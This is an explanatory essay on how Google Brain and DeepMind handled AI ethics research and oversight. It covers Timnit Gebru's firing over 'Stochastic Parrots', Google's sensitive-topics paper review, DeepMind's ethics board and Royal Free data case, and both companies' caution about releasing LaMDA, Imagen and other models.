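It seems fair to say that Google fired Gebru after she threatened to resign. Google's claim that she resigned has some basis, since she had said in writing that she would leave if it refused her conditions, and it did refuse them. But she had proposed to leave later, on a date she expected to negotiate. Google ended her employment at once and cited her email to the mailing list as a reason, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it were only accepting a resignation. Vice reported that under California law, a worker who gives notice for a future date and then loses the job immediately counts as fired. Bengio, her manager, hadn't known of any resignation.

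The reason for the firing is harder to establish. Two weeks afterwards, MIT Technology Review asked Gebru whether it had been about the paper. "I don't know," she answered, adding that she didn't think it was just about that. Later accounts often mention only the paper. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview with Gebru, introduces her as someone Google fired for writing it, and so does her publisher's description of her memoir, also titled *Deep Unlearning*. On her social media profile in 2026, Gebru says she was fired for writing about the dangers of language models and for raising awareness of discrimination at work. That fits the evidence from 2020 better, because Kacholia's message cited the email about diversity and not the paper's contents.

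### How Google reviewed other papers

In an email to staff, which Platformer also printed, Dean made two objections to the paper. The authors had shared it with reviewers only a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. The paper also "ignored too much relevant research", such as recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased.

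Google had a two-week rule, but its researchers often broke it. Employees who supported Gebru published figures from the internal review system showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. These employees had taken a side in the dispute, and their figures don't show what happened to late papers that criticised Google's technology. Still, if the figures are roughly right, lateness can't explain why Google ordered the retraction of a paper it had already approved.

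The objection about missing research was unusual. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information but "never for the quality of the literature review". The paper had 128 references. The draft mentioned some work on reducing the cost and bias of language models but argued that this work wasn't enough. Bender said she was very open to adding more.

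Dean may have been right about the carbon figures. In February 2021 he told staff that one of the paper's numbers was "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and that better statistics were available. Gebru answered that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source. Even if he was right, the authors could have fixed the number in an afternoon. Academic reviewers routinely ask for such corrections, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* dates the acceptance to nine days after Gebru's exit.

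Google had been nervous about ethics papers for years before this. In 2016 it delayed its first paper on fairness for months while managers debated whether to enter the subject. Simonite doesn't name the paper, but the description fits Moritz Hardt's work on equal opportunity. Mitchell had to attend rounds of meetings with lawyers over her first paper at Google, which was about detecting smiles equally well in people of different races and genders.

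In June 2020, according to three employees, Google made this caution official by adding a "sensitive topics" review to its usual checks for trade secrets. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed the change on 23 December. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The review covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving cars, religion and bias in Google's own services.

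Dave and Dastin found three papers that Google had asked authors to soften.

| Subject of the paper | What reviewers wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content, as YouTube does | A manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" | The authors removed all references to Google products, and a draft's concerns about disinformation and unfairness became a statement that such systems can promote accuracy and fairness |
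| Understanding a foreign language | A gentler reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The published version says that the authors used Google Translate and, separately, that they corrected inaccurate translations |
| Personal and copyrighted text that leaks from language models | Removal of the legal risks | Google published the paper after more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers |

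The paper on leaks is a good comparison for "Stochastic Parrots" because both were about dangers of large language models and were under review at Google at around the same time. Nicholas Carlini, a Brain researcher who later helped to write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, was one of its authors. He and his colleagues had shown that a model could reproduce text from its training data, including people's personal details and a page of a Harry Potter novel. In February 2021 he emailed hundreds of colleagues to complain about "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. He wrote that they had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had deleted references to Google's technology and to the leaking of copyrighted text. He called this "Big Brother stepping in". Google replied that it had no problem with the subject, and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms the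 researchers had used inaccurately.

Carlini's paper came out in edited form. Gebru had expected similar treatment, because reviewers had watered down her team's results before, but Kacholia offered her no edits. Other researchers at Google said that papers on AI often caused alarm inside the company but that authors could usually work through the objections. Google later said its managers had been less open with Gebru because they feared she would spread their comments around the company. That explanation concerns her conduct more than her paper. Dave and Dastin couldn't find out whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through the sensitive topics review at all.

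Google was still publishing on ethics. Dean said its researchers had produced more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Conflict arose when a paper's criticism applied to technology that Google was selling or planned to sell.

### Protest inside and outside Google

Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed an open letter that called Gebru's removal "unprecedented research censorship". By 15 December, over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed. SouthGATV's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry* reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised an investigation.

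On 16 December the remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote to Pichai. They asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, move Kacholia out of their line of management, and commit publicly to academic integrity. They also wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru. Fortune (2020) quoted their argument that ethics research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests". Nine Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI.

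FAccT published Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021 and dropped Google as a sponsor. The paper listed only four authors, leaving out Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson. Gebru's affiliation was given as Black in AI. Mitchell's lawyer said Google had ordered her name removed, and the fourth author is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The affiliation seems to be a joke about Gebru's six-page reply to Kacholia, which she had titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

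Google had supported the conference's forerunner when few other companies would, so losing its place as a sponsor was a clear sign of how far academics' trust in it had fallen. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies how AI affects society, turned down $60,000 in research funding from Google. Dean admitted in May that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

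### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's removal and set out to document it. According to sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept about alleged discrimination. The script triggered a security system, and Google locked her out of its network in January. Kahn (2021) described the lockout in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* as a possible prelude to firing her. Google fired her a month later.

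Google said it had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents". Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. These accounts are compatible, since an employee can break a rule about documents to gather evidence of discrimination. Most large companies would investigate somebody who ran a script to extract files from their systems. The accounts differ on what she took. Dismissal was harsh if she took mainly her own notes, as Google's insiders suggested, but many employers would have done the same if the files included other people's business documents, as Google said.

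Her case is therefore weaker evidence than Gebru's that Google punished criticism. But her departure meant the team had lost both of its leaders in eleven weeks.

### The reforms of 2021

The week it fired Mitchell, Google put Croak in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI, including what remained of the Ethical AI team. Croak, one of Google's few Black vice-presidents, had asked to read Gebru's paper the previous autumn. She told staff, "Please hold me fully responsible for trying to turn around that situation."

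On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean sent staff a memo about the investigation into Gebru's exit. Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", he wrote, according to CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. He regretted that some employees now doubted whether they belonged at the company. He apologised for how Google had handled the matter, but not for the decision.

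Dean also said that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews, which was close to what Gebru had asked for in her email to the mailing list. At a staff meeting that day, managers promised to change the review of papers by the end of June. They were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks early and guide researchers through review, and they said most papers would need no extra checks. Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing", and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google the previous September, to clarify it. The meeting also covered plans for consultants to study racial equity in the AI organisation. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) describes the meeting from a recording.

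Clearer rules would have helped Gebru, who learned of the objections to her paper six weeks after Google had approved it. But a Google source told Simonite that papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. The changes gave reviewers a more regular role and researchers a better idea of when to expect review, but Google did not promise to identify the reviewers, as Gebru had asked it to do in her case.

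Bengio resigned in April 2021, after 14 years at Google, and went to Apple. He had hired and defended the team, and his superiors had gone around him to remove one of its leaders. David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, had already quit over Gebru's treatment. Google said it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and planned to hire more. That may be true, but the Ethical AI team had been valuable because it was less closely tied to business priorities than the company's other ethics teams.

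Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent research group. In December 2020 she had said her case showed that researchers needed legal protection and more independent places to work, not that companies should do no ethics research. By 2026 she went further, telling Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for Scientific American, that the incentives in science should have nothing to do with corporations or the military. She also criticized the worries that inspired DeepMind. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called claims that AI threatens humanity's existence overblown and said technology leaders were using them to avoid regulation.

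### The Chatterjee case

A later dispute at Brain was about chip design, not ethics research. In May 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a Brain researcher, two months earlier. Chatterjee and several colleagues had written a paper disputing a 2021 Nature paper by other Google researchers on using reinforcement learning to lay out computer chips. Google refused to publish the rebuttal. Ghahramani said that Google had investigated the rebuttal's technical claims, that the rebuttal fell short of the company's standards, and that Google stood by the Nature paper.

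Google said it had dismissed Chatterjee for cause, and two of the Nature paper's authors accused him of a long campaign of misinformation against them. Chatterjee sued for wrongful termination, arguing that Google had punished him for objecting to claims he thought were false. Researchers outside Google were still arguing about the chip results in 2024. As with "Stochastic Parrots", Google decided whether its employees could publish criticism of the company.

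### Who made the decisions?

The Ethical AI team belonged to Google Research, but Fortune (2021) and Simonite both placed it inside Brain. Gebru sat near Dean in a Brain building and wrote to a Brain mailing list. Even if the team belonged to Brain in this everyday sense, the evidence about who did what suggests that Brain's leaders did not purge their own critics.

| Decision | Who made it | What remains unclear |
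|---|---|---|
| To reject "Stochastic Parrots" | Dean and Kacholia, according to Dean | Who first objected, and why after approval |
| To end Gebru's employment | Kacholia sent the email and Dean defended it | Who proposed it, and whether anyone above Dean agreed |
| To edit Carlini's paper | Google's lawyers, according to Carlini | Whether research managers asked for the changes |
| To fire Mitchell | Google, after an investigation of her use of company files | Which executives approved it |
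| To put Croak in charge of the ethics teams | Google's leadership | How much say the teams had |

The best evidence of who made the decision about the paper is Dean's email to staff, in which he referred to "the decision that Megan [Kacholia] and I ultimately made". This fits Gebru's memory that the objections began with other people, since Kacholia had told her of complaints from product leaders. Gebru said she suspected particular vice-presidents, whom she didn't name. She assumed somebody else had written Dean's email and couldn't imagine that he had started the process, though she was surprised that he had "signed off on it".

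Under both of the main theories, the pressure came from outside Brain. The first is that it was commercial. BERT was already helping to run Google's search engine, and an employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. The second is that ethics teams with closer ties to Google's products resented Gebru's team for working on their subject.

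The Brain researchers in this account mostly opposed what Google did. Bengio objected to its treatment of Gebru, and Carlini protested to hundreds of colleagues about the lawyers. But Brain had no chief executive or publication rules of its own, so neither man could do much more than complain or leave. Only Dean had both a long history in Brain and the power to stop what happened, and he went along with it.

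Most likely, the company's commercial interests made trouble over the paper probable, and particular managers made it much worse than it had to be. Google got what it wanted from Carlini's paper with a hundred emails and some changes of wording. Kacholia and Dean could have tried the same with Gebru, who had offered in writing to revise her paper.

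## Did DeepMind treat ethics research and outside oversight differently?

DeepMind seems to have treated its ethics researchers better than Google treated Timnit Gebru's team, but it failed to keep outside checks on its own work. In December 2021, a year after Google ordered Gebru to withdraw "Stochastic Parrots", DeepMind published a much longer paper on many of the same dangers, with all its authors' names on it. Before the 2023 merger, DeepMind was not publicly known to have dismissed any ethics or safety researcher over their work. However, its ethics board did no publicly known work, its health reviewers lasted just over two years, and Google refused the DeepMind founders' request for legal independence.

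### DeepMind's paper on language models

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. It draws them from research in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and other fields, and from news reports and campaign groups. It illustrates most of the risks with an invented exchange between a person and a chatbot.

| Risk area | Number of risks | How the harm arises | Example |
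|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | The model accurately reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data | It defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | 3 | The model reveals or works out private or dangerous information | It leaks somebody's personal details |
| Misinformation | 3 | The model rates false or poor information as likely text | It gives bad medical or legal advice |
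| Malicious uses | 4 | Somebody uses the model to do harm | It poses as a relative in an email to get a person's bank details |
| Human-computer interaction | 3 | People trust a chatbot too much or think of it as human | It tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist |
| Automation, access and environment | 4 | Some people get the benefits while others bear the costs | It produces imitations that take sales from human writers |

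In 2021, DeepMind's researchers labelled each risk from language models as observed or anticipated. Stereotyping was an observed risk: in one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 had linked "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Personalised scams, help with writing malware and reliance on chatbots for therapy were only anticipated at the time.

The first risk area contains the paper's most useful explanation. Developers train a language model to match human writing as closely as possible, so a model that does this very well will also reproduce people's prejudices. A developer can find some of these only by reading many answers. One fantasy story with a male villain is unobjectionable, but a model that never writes a female villain is biased. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Researchers had found that methods for reducing toxic language biased models against marginalised groups.

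Other researchers have used this work heavily. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from many earlier lists, used a later version of the taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited in the field.

### How it differed from "Stochastic Parrots"

Both papers cover prejudice, leaks of private data, misinformation, unequal benefits and energy use. Weidinger and colleagues cited "Stochastic Parrots" repeatedly, and one of them, Abeba Birhane, had co-written research that Bender and colleagues quoted.

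But Bender and colleagues asked how big is too big, and wanted researchers to consider the costs before deciding whether to build a model at all. Weidinger and colleagues assumed that labs would keep building large models and asked how to make them less harmful. They believed every risk on their list could feasibly be reduced, and they saw "tremendous potential" in the technology. They also accepted that some uses, such as certain kinds of surveillance, might be wrong even if the model worked perfectly.

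The papers' treatment of environmental impact shows the difference well. Bender and colleagues thought it should be the first consideration for models of this size, and concentrated on the energy used in training. The DeepMind paper covered only the energy needed to run a model after training. There was a reasonable case for this, since Nvidia had estimated that running models accounted for 80–90% of machine learning work. But it meant the ethics paper omitted the energy used to train Gopher, the language model DeepMind announced on the same day. The paper also omitted the working conditions of the people who label training data, which many ethics researchers consider a serious problem.

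Perhaps surprisingly for DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues left out superintelligence and any danger that depended on abilities several years away. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg commented on a draft, so the lab evidently accepted ethics research that didn't start from its founders' worries about AGI.

A Google executive would have found more to dislike in "Stochastic Parrots" than in the DeepMind paper, though neither was an attack on Google. "Stochastic Parrots" included a table of language models by number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts in training. Google's BERT had 340 million and its Switch-C had 1.57 trillion, over 4,600 times as many. Switch-C came out in January 2021, so it can't have been in the draft that Google rejected. Bender and colleagues described institutions as "seemingly competing" to make the largest model. The DeepMind paper also reported stereotyping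 by BERT, but many of its most striking examples came from GPT-3, a competitor's model. It quoted Google researchers approvingly on the need to make clear to users that a chatbot isn't a person.

DeepMind released a third paper that day that addressed part of the criticism of large models. It described Retro, a system that looks up relevant passages in a database while it writes. DeepMind said a Retro model with 7 billion parameters could match GPT-3, which is 25 times larger. A smaller model needs less energy, and researchers can see which passages Retro used. However, the database contained 2 trillion words, far more than anyone could document in the way Bender and colleagues had recommended.

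### Why DeepMind's paper caused no scandal

Journalists mostly treated the DeepMind paper as part of a product-style launch. Tech Brew's *DeepMind releases trio of papers on large language models* (2021) summarised it in a few lines after covering Gopher and Retro, and mentioned no dispute. Kahn (2021) was more sceptical in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, writing that DeepMind had "tried to inoculate itself" against calls to stop building such models.

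Academics don't seem to have judged the earlier paper more harshly, so the difference that needs explaining is how managers reacted. According to Bender's lecture slides (2022), the conference's reviewers had finished their main reviews of "Stochastic Parrots" before the press reported Gebru's exit, so publicity can't explain their verdict.

Timing probably helped DeepMind's paper get published. By late 2021, Google's treatment of Gebru had badly damaged its reputation, and suppressing a second paper on the same subject would have been reckless. Weidinger and colleagues began their paper in autumn 2020, around the time Bender and Gebru were working on theirs, so DeepMind hadn't simply commissioned it to repair that damage. Weidinger's team finished in summer 2021. The delay until December suggests that DeepMind held the paper back to accompany Gopher, which fits Kahn's suspicion about its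 purpose, although a report of that length could also have needed months of review.

DeepMind had also shown some tolerance earlier, in spring 2021, when its researchers warned in another paper that language models carried a high risk of harm and could make bad social norms harder to challenge. They cited "Stochastic Parrots", which had appeared the month before. VentureBeat's *Researchers detail systemic issues and risk to society in language models* contrasted this with Google's treatment of its own researchers.

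A DeepMind researcher who criticised language models in 2021 threatened very little of the company's income, though. DeepMind's vice-president of research, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told Kahn that the company had no plans to sell Gopher, while Google's search engine already used BERT. Gebru was also in a wider conflict with her managers, and nothing suggests that Weidinger's team had a similar one with theirs.

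The papers were probably received differently mainly because of their framing and the money at stake. DeepMind's managers may also have been more tolerant, but their approval of a paper that endorsed their plans and threatened no product is weak evidence of that. Stronger evidence would be their approval, before December 2020, of a paper urging Google to stop enlarging the models in its search engine. DeepMind doesn't seem to have published such a paper.

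Weidinger and colleagues thought the companies building the models had much of the responsibility for reducing these risks, because few outsiders had enough access to test the models. If that's right, it matters a lot who checks the companies.

### The ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, they asked Google for an ethics board. Neither company ever said who was on it. In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a profile of DeepMind, Hassabis said the names would probably come out "shortly". He also said DeepMind didn't yet need ethical advice on its experiments, because "We're nowhere near anything we would be worried about". He said the board was mainly getting everyone up to speed.

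By some accounts, the board had already failed by then. It reportedly held one informal meeting in 2015, after which Google and DeepMind effectively dropped it. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, hosted the meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, and left thinking the board was worthless, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of him.

A different account appeared in 2019, when 9to5Google, summarising an article in the magazine 1843, reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement supposedly gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The article's source considered this a solid legal protection.

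Both accounts could be true. A contract can give a board power over a future invention even if the board never meets, and in 2019 nobody thought DeepMind had built AGI. But such a board could do nothing about the systems DeepMind was actually building, and people could disagree about whether a system counted as AGI. The board also might not have been very independent, since 9to5Google reported a rumour that its members included all three founders.

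In 2016 Hassabis was also trying to set up an external board shared by several companies. That plan probably became the Partnership on AI, which Google and DeepMind helped found that September. The partnership publishes research and advice, but it can't block a member's actions.

### The Royal Free case

DeepMind's clearest ethical failure before the merger involved hospital records. In September 2015 it agreed with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, to develop Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when blood tests suggest a sudden kidney injury. The trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer in spring 2016.

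British hospitals can usually share a patient's records without asking if they do it to treat that patient. DeepMind and the Royal Free relied on this principle, but they had used the records to test their app, Streams, before any doctor depended on it, and most of the 1.6 million people would never need a kidney alert. In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law by not properly informing patients and by sharing far more records than the tests justified. The regulator required changes but didn't fine the Royal Free, which kept using Streams.

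The finding was against the trust because the trust was legally responsible for the data. DeepMind still accepted some of the blame. It admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the health service and its rules, and that it had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about patients. Nobody showed that DeepMind had passed the records to Google or used them for anything except Streams. Even so, its founders had neglected an ordinary duty to patients. They had worried about extinction and negotiated over the control of a hypothetical AGI, but that evidently didn't make DeepMind careful about privacy.

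DeepMind responded in July 2016, a few months after the New Scientist story, by taking the unusual step of appointing a panel of unpaid public figures to scrutinise its health work. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The reviewers could question staff, commission their own investigations and publish what they found. They had outside experts test the security of Streams, and in 2018 they raised doubts about how independent DeepMind's health team could be from Alphabet.

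That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google's new health division, and the panel ended. DeepMind had promised in 2016 that it would never link patients' data to Google accounts, products or services. It now argued that hospitals still controlled the data and that no data would move without their consent. This was a fair legal answer, and most of the hospitals later signed new contracts with Google. But many patients had reason to feel misled, because DeepMind had reassured them by stressing that it was separate from Google. The panel's members, who were best placed to check the new arrangement, had also lost their role.

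The panel was the best outside oversight DeepMind had. Its members were publicly named, had access to the company, and criticised it in print. But they could not stop a project or prevent Google from reorganising the team they were reviewing. The reorganisation ended their oversight, though Google probably wanted the health team for commercial reasons and not to escape the reviewers.

Google's own attempt at outside oversight went even worse. In spring 2019 it announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to one of the members. The council would have covered Brain's work along with the rest of Google's. Brain never had its own panel like DeepMind's health reviewers.

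### The ethics unit and Suleyman's removal

In October 2017, DeepMind started a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society. Its outside advisers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The unit had no authority over DeepMind's other teams. Sean Legassick, who helped lead the unit at the start, later wrote the language model paper with 22 others, so at least some of the unit's work continued under other names.

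*Llamas, Pizzas, Mandolins*, in the London Review of Books, credits Mustafa Suleyman with setting up the unit and pushing DeepMind towards projects with clear social benefits. He also ran the health work, which made him responsible for both DeepMind's most open experiment in oversight and its worst privacy mistake.

In 2019, after employees complained that Suleyman had bullied them, DeepMind took away most of his management duties. That December he announced that he was moving to a policy job at Google. He later apologised for his behaviour. No evidence suggests that the complaints were a pretext for getting rid of him because he wanted more oversight.

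Google ended Gebru's employment overnight, citing an email it considered inappropriate for a manager, but it gave Suleyman a vice-president's job after his own staff had formally complained about him. The contrast suggests that seniority was better protection at Google than good conduct, though it doesn't prove a double standard about ethics, because Suleyman was a co-founder of DeepMind and different executives were involved.

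Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, gives Suleyman more credit than earlier accounts did. According to *Book review*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, Mallaby describes him as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The book relies heavily on Hassabis, whom Mallaby interviewed for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. One might expect such a book to present Hassabis as the main champion of safety, which makes its praise for Suleyman more believable. If Mallaby is right, DeepMind's push for oversight depended a good deal on Suleyman, who lost his influence in 2019.

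### The bid for independence

The founders relied on more than the ethics board. DeepMind's senior managers spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. In late April 2021 they told staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*.

One of the founders' proposals was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit because, according to The Verge Today, they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. This casts doubt on the 2019 account of the ethics board. If the founders already had a contract that would keep AGI out of Google's control, they had much less reason to spend years asking for a new structure. They presumably thought the contract was too weak or would be hard to enforce against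 their employer.

Google had clear reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and covered its large losses for years, and it wanted some return. A nonprofit would have asked Google to keep paying for research it no longer controlled. DeepMind had little leverage because it needed Google's money and computers, and its founders had given up their strongest bargaining position when they sold the company.

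Independence might not have made DeepMind safer, either. An independent lab still needs someone to overrule its leaders when they're wrong, and a board chosen by the founders might not have done so. DeepMind would also have needed funding, perhaps from investors as impatient as Google. But the founders' request for independence is good evidence that they meant what they said in 2014, because they kept asking for a major concession long after the sale.

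In May 2021, the month its failed talks with DeepMind became public, Google announced plans to double the size of its AI ethics research team. It was willing to fund more ethics research but not to give up control of DeepMind, as we would expect if the parent company made these decisions.

Hassabis has since said that he redirected the energy spent on negotiating into building trust with Google, and that safety isn't about governance structures. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but this is also the most comfortable conclusion for someone who had lost the argument over structure. Google's 2026 military contract later severely tested that trust.

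### Did DeepMind punish its critics?

Before the merger, no DeepMind researcher is publicly known to have lost a job for work on ethics or safety, and no dispute over a blocked paper became public. Jan Leike left the safety team for OpenAI, but nobody reported that DeepMind had pushed him out.

How much this silence tells us depends on how likely a scandal would have been to come out. Suppose that a lab that punishes critics has a 30% chance of a public scandal over nine years, and that a tolerant lab has a 5% chance, because people sometimes make unfair accusations. (These figures are invented.) Somebody who starts by thinking the two kinds of lab equally likely, and then hears of no scandal, should put the chance that the lab punishes critics at

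0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

This is only slightly below the starting 50%. If a lab that punishes critics had an 80% chance of a scandal, the probability would fall to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%.

For the dismissal of a well-known ethics researcher, the higher figure seems more accurate. Gebru announced her exit on Twitter, and protests began almost immediately. DeepMind could hardly have kept a similar case quiet, especially after December 2020, when reporters were looking for one.

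Pressure on papers is much easier to hide. The public learned that Google had softened papers only because employees talked to reporters. A DeepMind manager could have talked a junior researcher out of pursuing a subject without leaving a record, and people who leave a company with a settlement often agree not to discuss it. Researchers may also have avoided subjects they expected to cause trouble.

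DeepMind's managers also had fewer reasons to interfere, because criticism of the lab's famous systems, such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, did Google no harm. Criticism of the health team was the main exception, but it came mostly from journalists, academics and the regulator, who were outside the company and could not be fired.

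## Which lab was more cautious about releasing its models?

Neither lab was clearly more cautious. Between 2020 and early 2023, Google Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind built some of the world's best language models and image generators, described them in papers, and kept the models inside the company. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced its own chatbot.

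| Model | Built by | Paper | Parameters | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Brain | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Chats |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Writes text |
| LaMDA | Google, including Brain researchers | January 2022 | 137 billion | Chats |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | Writes text |
| PaLM | Google Research | April 2022 | 540 billion | Writes text |
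| Flamingo | DeepMind | April 2022 | 80 billion | Answers questions about images |
| Imagen | Brain | May 2022 | 7.6 billion | Makes images |
| Parti | Google Research | June 2022 | 20 billion | Makes images |

### The chatbots Google kept back

Google didn't release Meena, a chatbot that learned from 40 billion words of public social media conversations. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which people judged whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was needed because a program that says only "I don't know" or "ok" makes sense 70% of the time. Meena's average on the two measures was 79%, compared with 86% for real people and 56% for the best rival chatbots. The researchers filtered out offensive replies and published sample conversations.

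The Meena team wanted to give outsiders limited access to the model, as OpenAI had done with its language model GPT-2. Google's leaders refused, saying Meena fell short of the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on it. He spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Fox Business also published the report as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

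Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, kept trying. Noam Shazeer, a Brain researcher and one of the transformer's inventors, joined him, and the team built a much larger chatbot called LaMDA. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and named Assistant, Search and Workspace as products that might benefit, according to 9to5Google (2023). De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open the chatbot to outside researchers, to build it into Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't allow the demo. Sundar Pichai personally asked the two men to stay, without promising a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a chatbot company.

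Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that the chatbot was sentient. He said the company dropped the idea because his conclusion was causing controversy internally. Google later fired Lemoine, and he is not a neutral source on the effect of his own claims. That August, Google did let small groups of people try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

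### How safe was LaMDA?

A Google spokesman told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day. LaMDA's test results support his claim.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, began with a list of safety objectives based on the AI Principles. They paid people to hold 8,000 conversations with the chatbot, including some in which they tried to provoke it, and paid others to judge whether each reply broke any of the objectives. LaMDA then learned to predict these judgments. When somebody wrote to it, it drafted several replies, discarded any that it rated as too likely to be unsafe, and ranked the rest by

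3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a human judge would describe the reply that way.

The researchers also trained LaMDA to check facts with a search tool. In one conversation, its first draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was ending when hers began. After two searches, LaMDA replaced this with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's interest in Japanese flower arranging.

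| Version of LaMDA | Safe replies | Factual replies that a known source supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before this training | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 137 billion, before | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 2 billion, after | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| 137 billion, after | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Making the model almost 70 times larger barely improved its safety, but the extra training cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%. The test conversations came from the set that included deliberate provocation, so ordinary users would presumably have seen fewer unsafe replies. But Assistant had more than 500 million users a month. If each had received one reply from LaMDA, even a hypothetical unsafe rate of one in 10,000 would have produced more than 50,000 unsafe replies a month. More than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies also had no known source.

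Thoppilan and colleagues also acknowledged that most of their testers found common faults but missed rare ones, that their objectives suited American society, and that their single safety score treated mild and serious offences alike. Marian Croak, by then the head of Google's responsible AI teams, was a co-author, as were all three Google researchers whose names were left off "Stochastic Parrots". People who understood the risks were therefore working on the model itself, and Google's refusal in 2021 to release LaMDA was easy to defend on safety grounds.

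### The image generators

Brain's researchers gave their clearest reasons for restraint when they announced Imagen. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) reported that people preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, but said that the researchers would not release the code or a public demo.

Saharia and colleagues worried that people would use Imagen for harassment and misinformation. They also worried about its training data. Nearly half of the roughly 860 million captioned images came from a public collection in which outside researchers had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. To explain what Imagen had inherited from its language model, Saharia and colleagues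 cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper Google had ordered Timnit Gebru to withdraw eighteen months earlier.

A month later, *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gave similar reasons for withholding Parti's models, code and data. The researchers feared deepfakes and had noticed that requests for wedding clothes produced mostly female, Western outfits. They often used animals instead of people in their sample pictures. But concern about harm evidently had less influence on what Google built than on what it released. The researchers trained Parti partly on the same public collection as Imagen, despite knowing what was in it, because it improved the results. The collection also led Parti to produce explicit images in some contexts.

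PaLM was the largest of these models, and outside developers had no access to it until March 2023, when Google announced a limited preview.

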